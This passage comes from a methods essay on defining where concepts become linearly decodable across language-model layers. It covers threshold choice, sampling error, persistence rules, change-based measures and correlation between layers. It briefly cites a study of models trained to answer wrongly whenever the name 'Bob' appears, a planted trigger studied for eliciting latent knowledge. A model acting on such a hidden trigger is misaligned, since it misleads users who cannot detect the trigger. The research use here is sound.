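Sampling error affects all the other kinds of level too. A layer whose true accuracy equals the level passes about half the time. With 200 items and a level of 0.70, a layer needs a true accuracy of about 0.75 to pass 95% of the time, while one at 0.65 still passes about 7% of the time. In the invented curve, layer 6 misses the 0.70 level because its probe classified 138 statements correctly instead of the required 140. A difference of two statements is too small to support conclusions about what happens at layer 6.

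Small test sets make this much worse. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used a level of 0.65 AUROC. In one combination of model and task, the probe passed with 0.708 on 16 items but scored 0.33 at the same layer on the 12 items in the test set. They advise treating that result as noise.

### A share of the peak

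The level can also be computed from the accuracy curve itself, most simply as $c = s \cdot \max M$, with $s$ often around 0.9. This level adapts to the difficulty of the task, so a dataset on which no layer gets above 0.75 still has a formed region.

A threshold set at 90% of a probe's peak accuracy can fall below chance. For a balanced yes/no label, where chance is 0.5, this happens whenever the peak is below about 0.556. If the peak is 0.55, for example, the threshold is 0.495, and a layer at chance counts as decodable. The obvious fix is to subtract chance from the accuracies before computing the threshold.

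Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, do this with AUROC. They trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested whether probes could still recover the right answer. Because they needed one layer to probe, they defined a set of informative layers:

$$\mathcal{I} = \{\ell : \mathrm{AUROC}(\ell) - 0.5 \ge 0.95\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5)\}$$

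They then took the earliest layer in the set. They had found that probes from middle layers carried over better to the prompts with "Bob" than probes from later layers, which was a good reason to prefer the first layer that was nearly as good as the best.

This formula is a sensible way to choose a layer but a poor test of whether a concept has formed. If the best AUROC is only 0.52, the level is 0.519 and the set still contains at least one layer. The set is empty only if no layer reaches 0.5, in which case Mallen and colleagues fall back on the middle layer. A definition of a formed region based on this formula therefore also needs a minimum AUROC that the peak must reach.

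*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses another level tied to the peak. Its "layer range" contains every layer whose accuracy is within one standard deviation of the best, with the standard deviation measured across five rounds of cross-validation. A noisier measurement therefore gives a wider range. For the hardest target, whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer an obscure question correctly, there were only 153 items and the range covered nearly the whole network. The paper warns against reading that peak as a claim about depth. The range is best read here as showing uncertainty about where the peak is, whereas a formed region should be a set of layers that all do well.

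### A share of the gain over the first layer

If the first layer already scores well, a researcher may care more about where the remaining improvement happens. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, define

$$\ell_{90} = \min\{\ell : M_\ell \ge M_0 + 0.9\,(\max M - M_0)\}$$

where $M_0$ is the score at the first layer. For the invented curve, $M_0$ is 0.56 and the peak is 0.89. The gain is 0.33, so the level is $0.56 + 0.9 \times 0.33 = 0.857$, which layer 9 is the first to reach.

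The measure $\ell_{90}$ was needed for probes of Boltz-1, a model that predicts how proteins and the molecules that bind to them fit together. The probes predicted which parts of a protein line a binding pocket. This information was decodable above the shuffled-label level at all 48 blocks for all four groups of proteins, so the onset was the first block for every group. $\ell_{90}$ did differ between groups, because it leaves out the score already reached at the first block. That starting score would have dominated a threshold set as a share of the absolute score.

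They acknowledge that noise in the peak accuracy affects the measure. If layer 11 of the invented curve had by chance scored 0.91 instead of 0.89, the level would have been 0.875 and the answer would have moved from layer 9 to layer 10. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so on a curve with a long, flat top, the error is usually toward a later layer.

The level also depends on which layer counts as the first. Suppose a last-token probe scores 0.50 on the embedding output, 0.80 after the first transformer layer and 0.90 at its peak. The level is 0.86 if $M_0$ comes from the embedding output and 0.89 if it comes from the first transformer layer. The first choice is equivalent to measuring the gain from chance.

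Another problem is that the formula picks out a layer even when accuracy barely rises. If accuracy goes from 0.52 to 0.56 on 200 items, the whole rise is about one standard error, but some layer will still be the first to reach 90% of it.

### A margin over a surface baseline

To claim that a layer provides something the words alone do not, a researcher can set the level at $c = B + \delta$, where $B$ is the accuracy of a text-only classifier on the same items and $\delta$ is a margin. Of the five kinds of level, only this one accounts for how much accuracy the wording alone can provide on a dataset like HateEval.

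The probe has to meet the required level at the layer that the claim is about. Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. They sampled ten answers to each question and trained probes to predict, before the model began to answer, whether those answers would disagree unusually often. A combination of model and task qualified only if the probe at some depth reached 0.65 and beat both shuffled labels and a TF-IDF classifier. However, they defined the onset as the first depth where the probe reached 0.65 and did so again at the next depth tested, whether or not it beat the TF-IDF classifier at the onset.

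A probe can meet the two requirements at different layers. In 12 of the 24 qualifying combinations, including 9 of the 11 that involved factual questions, the probe at the onset failed to beat TF-IDF. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about obscure subjects, the onset was layer 1, where the probe's AUROC was 0.697 and the text classifier's was 0.788. The probe reached 0.863 at a later layer, so the hidden states did eventually add information. Ghosh and colleagues rightly conclude that the early onsets are not evidence of computation. Requiring the probe to beat the text baseline as well would have moved many of these onsets to later layers.

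A margin also has sampling error. If exactly one of the probe and the text classifier is right on 30% of 200 items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is nearly 4 points. A 10-point margin is then convincing, but a 5-point margin could easily be luck. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines and cautions that this slightly favours the probe, so a margin of a couple of points means little.

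The margin can also be impossible to reach. If the text classifier scores 0.92, no probe can beat it by 10 points. The formed region would then be empty because of the dataset, not the model.

### Raw or rescaled accuracy

A share of the gain is equivalent to stretching the curve so that it runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the peak, and then applying a fixed level:

$$r_\ell = \frac{M_\ell - M_0}{\max M - M_0}$$

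The best argument for staying with raw accuracy is that this rescaling makes weak concepts look like strong ones. Curves that peak at 0.58 and 0.98 both reach 1 after rescaling. In the protein study, the group with the latest $\ell_{90}$ also had the lowest peak, 0.270 against 0.476 for another group (on a score suited to rare positives). A reader who saw only the rescaled curves could tell that the information accumulated late, but not that there was much less of it.

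Subtracting a starting score from a curve also hides where chance level is. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) subtracts the layer-0 score from each of its curves, and the curve for reasoning in Gemma-2-2B is below zero from layer 6 to layer 14. The probe scores lower in those layers than at layer 0, but it may still be well above chance in all of them. The raw scores would show whether it is.

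However, raw accuracy also depends on factors unrelated to the layer, such as class balance, as CommonClaim showed, and the probe's cut-off. On film-review sentences, LLaMA-7B's probe at a quarter of the model's depth had an accuracy of 0.513 but an AUROC of 0.913. Its F1 of 0.676 is about what a classifier would get by calling every review positive. The probe ranked the reviews well, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. Requiring an accuracy of 0.7 would therefore exclude a layer where sentiment is clearly decodable.

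Wrong labels lower the curve as well. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a probe with true accuracy $a$ has an expected measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)a$$

With 10% wrong labels, a perfect probe scores 0.90, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 0.74. Applied to the invented curve, this shrinks the region at 0.80 from layers 8–14 to layers 10–12. The region at 90% of the gain is still layers 9–13, because the errors shift and compress all the accuracies in the same way and the rescaling undoes it. (In practice, errors in the training labels would also make the probes worse.)

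Task difficulty is harder to deal with. Jin and colleagues presented their datasets to three language models as ordinary questions, and the models averaged 69.7% on StrategyQA and 92% on the city statements. To reach a level of 0.7 on StrategyQA, a linear probe must therefore be about as accurate as the models' own answers, whereas on the city statements it can be much less accurate than the models and still reach that level.

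Raw accuracy still seems the better basis for the main result, provided that the classes are balanced. Readers can see its distortions if the paper reports the class sizes, label quality and text baseline. Rescaling discards the height of the curve, and readers can't recover it unless the paper also reports the raw values. The share of the gain is useful as a second measure, especially when every layer is above chance.

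### Levels chosen after seeing the curve

All of these levels are defensible and none would look odd in a methods section, so it is easy to choose one that gives the answer you want. With the invented curve, someone who expects the concept to form early can use 0.65 and report layer 4, while someone who expects it to form halfway through can use 0.80 and report layer 8. Moving the level from 0.70 to 0.69 closes the gap at layer 6.

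The simplest protection is to fix the level in advance. Ghosh and colleagues recorded a level of 0.65 before their study, and Rahimimovassagh and colleagues chose $\ell_{90}$ after inspecting only one of their four groups. This is not always enough, because other parts of the procedure can still change. Ghosh and colleagues first tested five depths and found earlier onsets for factual questions than for mathematics, but the difference was only marginally significant ($p = 0.052$ in an exact test). They then tested 21 depths and required two consecutive passes, and $p$ fell to 0.004. They state that they designed this second analysis after seeing the first. It also reused the same sampled answers, so it examines the original data in more detail but does not independently confirm the result.

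Circularity can arise even with a level fixed in advance, if the same items are used both to select the layers and to measure their accuracy. For example, if a layer with a true accuracy of exactly 0.70 is tested on 200 items against a level of 0.70, it usually passes because chance has raised its score. Its measured accuracy when it passes averages about 0.726. An average over the formed region will include this upward bias from every layer near the boundary.

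Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the held-out items in two, using one half to define the region and the other to measure accuracy within it. Related items should stay in the same half, as in any other split. A researcher who chooses the level by looking at a curve should plot that curve from the first half only. Repeating the analysis with the halves swapped uses all the data, and if the region moves a lot between the two runs, its location is unreliable.

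*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied this idea to choosing a single layer. It selected the best layer on one held-out split, then used the other split to compare that layer with the one used in the rest of the paper. Their AUROCs differed by at most 0.006 for every model and concept. The choice of layer mattered little here because the curves were flat, varying by at most 0.04 from three eighths of the depth upward. It would matter more with a few hundred items and an uneven curve.

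Splitting the items into two halves prevents the accuracy reported for the region from being inflated, but makes the region's boundaries less certain. A layer with a true accuracy of 0.75 scores below 0.70 about 12% of the time when measured on 100 items, compared with about 5% on 200.

### Reporting several levels

No single accuracy level is correct, so it helps to show how much the decodable region changes with the level chosen. For the invented curve, raising the level from 0.65 to 0.80 moves the region's start from layer 4 to layer 8 and its end from layer 16 to layer 14. Layers 8 to 14 count as decodable at every level in that range, so a claim that the concept is decodable there is much safer than a claim about where the region starts.

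The steeper the accuracy curve, the less the start moves when the level changes. LLaMA-13B's accuracy on the city statements rises from 0.481 at the first layer to 0.985 at a quarter of the depth, so any level from 0.50 to 0.98 puts the start in the first quarter. On StrategyQA, the same model's accuracy passes 0.65 at every listed depth from 25% onward, 0.70 only from 50% to 83%, and 0.75 only at 50%, and it never passes 0.80. The concept would therefore count as forming at mid-depth if the level were 0.70 or 0.75, but not if it were 0.65 or 0.80.

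*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares different thresholds for a detector of harmful prompts. The detector uses an onset layer, the first layer where a score exceeds the 90th percentile of its training values. Changing the percentile to anywhere between 70 and 95 altered the detector's F1 by at most 0.9 points out of 100. This is good evidence that the detector's performance doesn't depend on the exact threshold, but weaker evidence that the onset layer is stable, because the detector also uses other features and the onset could move by several layers without much effect on F1. When the claim is about layers, the results table should list the layers that pass at each threshold.

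Regions that appear at only one setting deserve particular caution. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) looks for regions in GPT-2-XL using the separation between two classes instead of probe accuracy. An earlier analysis found a second region for causation near layer 13, but with the current data that region no longer meets the detection threshold, while the main region at layer 25 still does.

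## Turning threshold crossings into a start, an end and a range

At a level of 0.70, layer 5 and layers 7 to 16 of the invented 16-layer curve pass. A researcher could report this as "decodable from layer 5", "decodable from layer 7 onward" or "decodable in layers 5 to 16". These descriptions differ in how they treat layer 6, which misses the level by two statements, and in whether they give an end as well as a start.

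### First and sustained crossings

The simplest onset is the first layer at or above the level $c$:

$$\ell_{\text{first}} = \min\{\ell : M_\ell \ge c\}$$

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* uses this rule with a level of 0.6. On the invented curve, that level gives layer 3, while a level of 0.70 gives layer 5.

One layer that scores high by chance is enough to satisfy this rule, and every layer whose true accuracy is below the level is another opportunity for that to happen. The first crossing therefore tends to come too early, especially when the curve approaches the level slowly. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues cite statistical work that finds this bias and recommends change-point detection, which estimates where the behaviour of a series changes rather than where it first crosses a threshold. They still used a threshold because they had preregistered it.

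The usual protection is a persistence rule, which requires $k$ layers in a row to reach the level:

$$\ell_k = \min\{\ell : M_\ell \ge c,\; M_{\ell+1} \ge c,\; \dots,\; M_{\ell+k-1} \ge c\}$$

With $k = 2$, the onset of the invented curve moves from layer 5 to layer 7 because layer 6 does not meet the threshold. The onset is also layer 7 with $k = 3$. By convention, the onset is the first layer of the run, although the researcher needs the later layers to confirm it. A concept that becomes decodable only at the last layer therefore has no onset when $k$ is 2 or more.

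The same kind of rule works for other sequences of measurements, such as checkpoints saved during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses it to find when 35 categories of words become decodable as Pythia-160M, a small language model, learns. The onset is the first checkpoint where balanced accuracy reaches 0.55 or the starting accuracy plus 5 points, whichever is higher, and stays at or above that threshold for the next two checkpoints. All the onsets fall between training steps 128 and 1,000, and 19 of them are at step 256.

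A persistence rule can also put the onset too late. If layers 5 and 6 both have a true accuracy of 0.71 but layer 6 scores 0.69 by chance, the rule moves a correct onset two layers deeper. How well the rule guards against lucky scores depends on how strongly the errors of neighbouring layers are correlated. Reporting the onset both with and without the rule takes no extra probing. If the two onsets agree, the choice of rule doesn't matter, and if they are far apart, the start of the region is uncertain.

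### Gaps and separate regions

Once the start is settled, the researcher still has to decide what to do with layers that fail in the middle. Common-sense rules give three different regions for the invented curve at 0.70:

| Rule | Formed region |
|---|---|
| Every layer that passes | 5 and 7–16 |
| Everything from the first pass to the last | 5–16 |
| Passing layers, with one-layer gaps filled | 5–16 |
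| Only runs of at least two layers | 7–16 |
| The longest run | 7–16 |

The second and third rules give the same region here only because the gap is one layer wide. If layers 6 to 9 had all failed, taking everything from the first pass to the last would still have included those four layers, even though the concept would not have been decodable there by the researcher's own standard. Filling gaps only up to a stated width avoids this.

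The dip may be due to chance, which is worth checking before reporting two regions. The layer 5 probe classified 142 statements correctly and the layer 6 probe 138. If exactly one probe was right on 20 of the statements, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 statements, so a dip of four could easily be due to chance.

A large dip can also come from the probe's cut-off. Jin and colleagues report that a probe of LLaMA-7B on film-review sentences has an accuracy of 0.678 at the first layer, 0.513 at a quarter of the depth and 0.847 at half. The AUROC rises across the same three points, from 0.744 to 0.913 to 0.954, so the dip in accuracy comes from a misplaced cut-off. Applying a threshold of 0.60 to the accuracy would wrongly split a single region in two.

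*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* avoids the problem of gaps by measuring "encoding breadth", the share of layers at or above the level. At a level of 0.70, the invented curve has a breadth of 11/16, or 0.69. Breadth is useful alongside an onset, but it doesn't show which layers reach the level. A concept decodable in layers 1 to 11 has the same breadth as one decodable in layers 6 to 16 or in eleven layers scattered across the network.

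### Where the region ends

Many studies report only an onset, which invites readers to assume that the concept stays decodable from there to the last layer. Gemma-7B's scores on Coinflip show how wrong this can be. Coinflip asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have each flipped it or left it alone. In Jin and colleagues' results, the probe's accuracy changes with depth as follows:

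| First layer | 25% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.690 | 0.605 | 0.765 | 0.880 | 0.785 | 0.570 |

At a level of 0.70, the region starts somewhere between 25% and 50% of the depth and ends somewhere between 83% and the last layer. "Decodable from mid-depth onward" would be false for the last layer, which produces the model's output. The whole dataset has only 500 questions, so the first layer misses the level by just one or two. If the probe there had got those right, the first-crossing rule would have put the onset at layer 1, even though accuracy then drops to 0.605.

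Other curves never fall back below the threshold, so they have no end to report. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B to tell its refusals from its wrong answers, and accuracy rises all the way to the deepest block. With the threshold at 0.70, the invented curve's region also reaches the last layer, but accuracy has already fallen from 0.89 to 0.72 by then, and a slightly higher threshold would end the region earlier. Reporting the accuracy at the last layer distinguishes these two cases.

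The end of the region can be defined with a persistence rule like the one for the start, as the last passing layer before two consecutive failures. At a level of 0.80, layers 15 and 16 of the invented curve both fail, so the region ends at layer 14. At 0.75, only layer 16 fails, and there is no layer 17 to confirm that the region ended at layer 15.

An end is weaker evidence about the model than a start. If a probe on the last token stops working at layer 15, the network may have removed the information or may only have rearranged it into a form that a linear probe reads less well. The safest wording is that the label is no longer linearly decodable from that position.

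### Coarse depth grids

These rules all assume that the researcher probed every layer. Suppose the researcher probes only every fourth layer of the invented curve. Starting from layer 4 gives scores of 0.66, 0.81, 0.89 and 0.72, so the onset at the 0.70 threshold is layer 8. Starting from layer 1 gives 0.56, 0.71, 0.86 and 0.87, so the onset is layer 5. Neither set includes layer 6, so the gap there disappears. Layer 5 also passes the two-in-a-row rule, because the next probed layer, layer 9, is above the threshold too.

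A persistence rule therefore means different things on different grids. If the grid points are spaced at 25% of the depth, neighbouring points in a 28-layer model are seven layers apart. Passing at both is better evidence of a lasting signal than passing at two adjacent layers, but the six layers in between are untested.

Grids can also distort comparisons between models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes models for information about the characters in words, first took the best score among every fourth layer. That gives an 80-layer model about twenty chances at a high score and a 24-layer model about six, so the deeper model would tend to look better even if both were equally good. The final analysis used twelve evenly spaced layers in every model and chose the best layer on separate data. Picking the peak then biased accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on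 the task.

Using twelve points per model equalises the number of chances to cross the threshold, but the points are about two layers apart in a 24-layer model and seven apart in an 80-layer one. The onset is therefore equally precise as a fraction of depth, but much less precise in layers for the deeper model.

### An onset study of Qwen2.5 models

The study by Ghosh and colleagues shows how the grid, the persistence rule and the surface baseline interact. They tested whether probes become informative earlier for recall questions than for reasoning questions. Their models had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with both a base and an instruction-tuned version of the largest, and they ran each model on six sets of 500 questions. Three sets tested factual knowledge, using PopQA questions about well-known subjects, PopQA questions about obscure ones, and SimpleQA, a collection of deliberately hard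 short-answer questions. The other three tested mathematics, using GSM8K (school word problems) and the easier and harder levels of MATH.

The probe predicted, from the last token of the prompt, whether the sampled answers would vary in meaning more than the median for that model and question set. Ghosh and colleagues trained it on 60% of the questions and computed the AUROC on another 20%, about 100 questions. With that many questions, the standard error is roughly 0.05 when the AUROC is near 0.65.

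The registered test measured five depths (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%) and defined the onset as the first depth where the probe scored at least 0.65. On average, reasoning onsets came 13.6 percentage points of depth later than factual ones (95% interval 2.3 to 27.3). Every onset was at 25%, 50% or 75%, so a few cases accounted for most of the difference. Removing two GSM8K cases with onsets at 75% reduced the gap to 6.1 points.

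In the follow-up that they designed after seeing these results, with 21 depths and two consecutive passes required, the gap grew to 21.3 points, with an interval from 9.7 to 33.1. The 24 qualifying combinations of model and question set had these onsets:

| Question set | Onsets (% of depth) | Onsets where the probe did worse than TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, well-known subjects | 5, 5, 5 | 3 of 3 |
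| PopQA, obscure subjects | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3 of 4 |
| SimpleQA | 5, 5, 15, 15 | 3 of 4 |
| GSM8K | 30, 40, 60, 60 | 0 of 4 |
| MATH, easier levels | 5, 5, 40, 45, 50 | 2 of 5 |
| MATH, harder levels | 5, 5, 5, 15 | 1 of 4, and one tie |

Part of the growth in the gap comes from the finer grid, because a five-depth grid records an onset at 5% as 25%. Rounding all 24 of the finer onsets up to the five-depth grid would shrink the gap from 21.3 to 17.3 points. The earliest possible onset on the finer grid was 5%, because, as a check on the method, a combination qualified only if the probe's AUROC at 0% depth was within 0.10 of 0.50. Nine of the eleven factual onsets are at 5%. The persistence rule and the grid changed together, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed.

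The table fits poorly with the idea that reasoning takes more layers, because the harder MATH problems have earlier onsets than the easier ones and much earlier onsets than GSM8K. Ghosh and colleagues have no confirmed explanation for the early MATH onsets. They report that the gap comes mainly from GSM8K and falls to 12.6 points without it, with an interval whose lower bound is 1.3. They had also predicted earlier onsets in larger models, but the data did not support this.

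A better explanation for the pattern is how well a question's wording predicts the label. In 17 of the 24 combinations, the TF-IDF classifier's AUROC was at least 0.66, and 16 of those have an onset at 5% or 15%. In the other seven it was lower, and six of those have an onset between 30% and 60%. The seventh is the combination whose probe was tested on only 16 items. One would expect this pattern if the first few layers simply collect the question's words at the last token. If the words alone are enough to reach 0.65, the probe reaches 0.65 almost immediately. The onsets then mostly show which labels can be predicted from wording, and the comparison between recall and reasoning is largely a comparison between datasets.

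The choice of threshold also affects the onset. The probe's AUROC was below 0.70 at ten of the 24 onsets, so raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.70 would have moved or removed all ten. The 3-billion-parameter model's onset at 60% depth on GSM8K would have disappeared, because the highest AUROC at any depth was 0.676.

### Definitions based on change

Some researchers avoid a fixed level by looking for the layers where accuracy changes. Jin and colleagues divide the accuracy at each layer by the accuracy at the layer before:

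$$\beta_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_{i-1}}$$

They define two points from this ratio, both as a share of the model's $d$ layers. The jumping point is the first layer where accuracy rises by at least 10%, and the converging point, as they print it, is the last layer where accuracy changes by less than 3%:

$$J = \min\left\{\tfrac{i}{d} : \beta_i \ge 1.1\right\} \qquad C = \max\left\{\tfrac{i}{d} : |\beta_i - 1| < 0.03\right\}$$

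The invented curve has no jumping point because no single step is big enough, although accuracy climbs from 0.56 to 0.89 in total. The largest ratio is at layer 8, where accuracy rises 9.5%, from 0.74 to 0.81.

Whether a curve has a jumping point depends partly on how many layers the model has. On the city statements, Gemma-2B's accuracy rises from 0.446 at the first layer to 0.940 a quarter of the way through the model. That takes only about four layers, so at least one step must be well over 10%. LLaMA-13B's accuracy rises by a similar amount, from 0.481 to 0.985, but over about ten layers. Its average step is around 8%, so accuracy could rise that far without any single step reaching 10%.

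Noise can also create jumping points. Near chance, a 10% rise is just 5 percentage points. Suppose the probes at all 32 layers have learned nothing, and in each pair of neighbouring layers, one probe is right and the other wrong on 40 of 200 test items. The standard error of each step is then about 3 points, and the curve will contain one or two jumps of 5 points or more on average.

The converging point of the invented curve is layer 13, where accuracy falls from 0.89 to 0.87. Jin and colleagues number layers from 0, so their formula gives 12/16, or 75% of the depth. Layer 13 is the end of the plateau, but most readers would expect a converging point to mark its start, at layer 10.

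The printed formula is hard to reconcile with Jin and colleagues' discussion. They describe CommonClaim as stable in early layers and the emotion datasets as converging in intermediate ones. A curve that levels off early and stays flat keeps changing by less than 3% until the end, so the printed maximum would put its converging point at or near the last layer. Their plotted values may come from a different rule. Taking the first small change instead of the last would give layer 6 on the invented curve, where accuracy dips from 0.71 to 0.69. Requiring two small changes in a row gives layer 10. Anyone who reuses the measure should state which version they computed.

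Under the 3% tolerance, slow growth can wrongly count as convergence. If accuracy starts at 0.50 and rises by 2% at every layer, every step counts as converged, even though accuracy reaches 0.74 after 20 layers.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* defines a "belief point" as the layer with the largest single-step rise in the average probe score of positive examples, such as toxic texts for a toxicity probe. If we use accuracy instead of the score, the invented curve's belief point is layer 8, one layer after the sustained onset at 0.70. Any curve that rises has a belief point, however small the rise. For truthfulness, the belief point is layer 14 in Gemma-2-2B but layer 1 in Llama-3.2-1B, and the average score at that layer is only 0.11.

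The belief point also leaves out the negative examples. If the scores of toxic and harmless texts rise together, perhaps because the hidden-state vectors get longer, the measure will register a jump even though the probe separates the classes no better than before. The paper uses the belief point to pick a layer for closer study, which can be reasonable, but it doesn't show that a concept became decodable at that layer.

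### The Concept Allocation Zone

*The Concept Allocation Zone* offers the most elaborate change-based scheme. James Henry, an independent researcher, published it in May 2026 and issued a corrected version in August that withdrew several of the original claims. It replaces the probe with a measure called separation, the distance between the average hidden states of two classes, $A$ and $B$, divided by the typical spread within a class:

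$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_A^{(\ell)} - \bar{h}_B^{(\ell)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B^{(\ell)}\right)}}$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the within-class variance summed over all dimensions of the hidden state. Computing the separation requires no training, and it is 0 when the two averages are equal.

Separation isn't interchangeable with probe accuracy. Suppose the class averages are 1 unit apart in a direction where each class has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other directions bring the total spread to 10. Separation is then 0.1, although a linear probe could tell the classes apart almost perfectly. Henry acknowledges that two layers with equal separation can differ in how well the best classifier performs.

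Velocity is the change in separation from one layer to the next, after smoothing over three layers. For a curve with one peak, the zone starts where velocity first exceeds half its maximum for two consecutive layers and ends where velocity turns negative for two. With accuracy above chance as a rough stand-in for separation, the invented curve's zone runs from layer 2 to layer 12. Because the zone covers the layers where the classes are moving apart, it includes layer 2, where accuracy is 0.58, barely above chance, and excludes layer 13, where accuracy is 0.87. The formed region at 0.70 instead covers the layers where a probe can tell the classes apart.

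Many of the separation curves had more than one peak. Across 35 models and seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and causation, Henry found an average of 2.2 zones per concept per model. He identified these zones from the peaks themselves instead of from velocity. The boundary between two zones is a saddle point, the lowest point between neighbouring peaks. The first zone starts at the first layer and the last zone ends at the last layer.

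As a result, the zones cover the whole network, and every layer belongs to one. For causation in GPT-2-XL, a single zone spans all 48 layers. Saying that layer 3 is inside a zone for causation is therefore no evidence that causation is decodable at layer 3. Henry makes the same point and gives each zone a score to show how pronounced it is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{prominence}}{\bar{S}} \times \left(1 + \frac{C(\ell_{\text{peak}})}{\bar{C}}\right) \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{width}}{N}}$$

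Prominence is the height of the peak above the higher of the saddle points on either side, and $\bar{S}$ is the average separation over all layers. $C$ is coherence, the share of the variance in the hidden states that lies along their main direction, and $\bar{C}$ is its average. $N$ is the number of layers, and the last factor favours wide zones. In OPT-2.7B, causation has three zones, with peaks at layers 1, 4 and 23 and scores of 0.04, 0.87 and 0.30.

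The number of zones depends on how small a peak the researcher accepts. In GPT-2-XL, lowering the minimum prominence from 10% to 0.5% of the highest separation raised the count from seven to ten across the seven concepts. The invented curve is also sensitive to this setting. Measured from chance, its highest point is 0.39, and the dip after layer 5 is 0.02 deep, which is about 5% of that height and a difference of four statements out of 200. The 10% setting gives one zone and the 0.5% setting gives two. Henry's procedure doesn't merge the two, because it merges zones only when the dip between them is less than 3% of the highest peak.

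A single range can still hide differences between two peaks. In 34 cases with more than one peak, Henry compared the directions that separate the classes at the shallow and deep peaks. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept. Identical directions would give 1, and unrelated ones about 0.02. The two peaks may therefore reflect different information that predicts the same label, or one direction may rotate gradually with depth, but the data don't show which. Henry had predicted that the shallow direction would be more similar than the deep one to the embeddings of relevant words, but both were almost unrelated to them.

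Henry published the scheme's seven predictions before running the full analysis, and none of them held up in the August version. This counts against the theory of how concepts form more than against the zones as a description of a curve's shape. A claim about decodability requires an accuracy threshold in addition to the zones. A researcher can use the saddle points to decide whether a curve has one peak or several, and then list the layers around each peak that reach the threshold.

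### Centre of gravity

An older way to summarise depth uses neither a level nor a boundary. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues trained a single probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers of BERT, and let training set the weights. They then averaged the layer numbers using those weights, which gives a centre of gravity:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, w_\ell}{\sum_\ell w_\ell}$$

*The Concept Allocation Zone* credits this work with establishing that shallow layers encode mostly grammatical features and deeper ones features of meaning.

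The same average works for a depth curve if each layer is weighted by its accuracy above chance. The invented curve's centre of gravity is then layer 10.0. A single test score has little effect on it. Raising layer 6 from 0.69 to 0.71 closes the gap at the 0.70 threshold and moves the sustained onset from layer 7 to layer 5, but shifts the centre by only 0.02 layers. However, the centre doesn't show where the region starts or ends, and it can also fall where the concept is not decodable. For example, if accuracy is equally high in layers 2 to 4 and 12 to 14 and at chance everywhere else, the centre is layer 8.

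## Why the layers of one model are not independent replicates

The 32 probe accuracies in a 32-layer model's depth curve are not independent measurements of how decodable a concept is, because probes at neighbouring layers tend to be right and wrong about the same test items. Averaging them therefore reduces the sampling error by much less than a factor of √32, or nearly six, which is the reduction independent errors would give.

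### Where the dependence comes from

Because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, neighbouring hidden states are similar. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured this similarity with CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares how two layers arrange the same inputs:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H, H') = \frac{\lVert H'^\top H \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^\top H \rVert_F \, \lVert H'^\top H' \rVert_F}$$

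$H$ and $H'$ hold the two layers' hidden states, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of states is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

Gahtan and colleagues show that the states would be similar even if each layer's update were unrelated to the others. If the updates also have equal variance, the CKA between layer $i$ and a deeper layer $j$ is $i/j$. That gives 0.91 for layers 10 and 11, 0.97 for layers 31 and 32, and 0.50 for layers 16 and 32.

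The layers also share their test items and labels. A statement about a town that rarely appears in the model's training data will be hard to classify at any layer, and one wrong label among Jalal-Kamali's 100 prompts can distort the scores at all 20 probed layers.

Similar states lead to correlated sampling errors because the probes share these test items. If each of the 32 probes had its own 200 test items, a lucky draw at one layer would not raise the score at the next, however similar their states were. But that would take 6,400 items, and a researcher with that many would do better to score every layer on all of them, which gives a more precise average and fairer comparisons between layers.

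All the layers of a model come from one training run, which adjusted them together. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, computed the Jacobian of each layer in more than 30 models. This matrix describes how a small change in the incoming hidden state changes the layer's update. The main directions of these matrices lined up across layers in trained models but not in untrained ones. In two Pythia models, the alignment grew during training and became strongest between neighbouring layers. Anything peculiar to a run, such as its random starting weights or the order of its training data, can therefore affect many layers at once.

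### How similar the layers are

Gahtan and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of web text through sixteen language models with 6 to 64 layers. The average CKA between neighbouring layers ranged from 0.856 in Pythia-160M to 0.988 in the two larger OLMo-2 models, and was 0.964 in Llama-3.1-8B. CKA is biased slightly upward on finite data, and unrelated random states with 1,024 dimensions scored 0.093 instead of 0. They also cite earlier work that used a different measure and found similarities above 0.99 between adjacent layers. Removing the part carried over from the previous layer lowered those similarities substantially, which supports the view that the residual stream is the main cause of the similarity.

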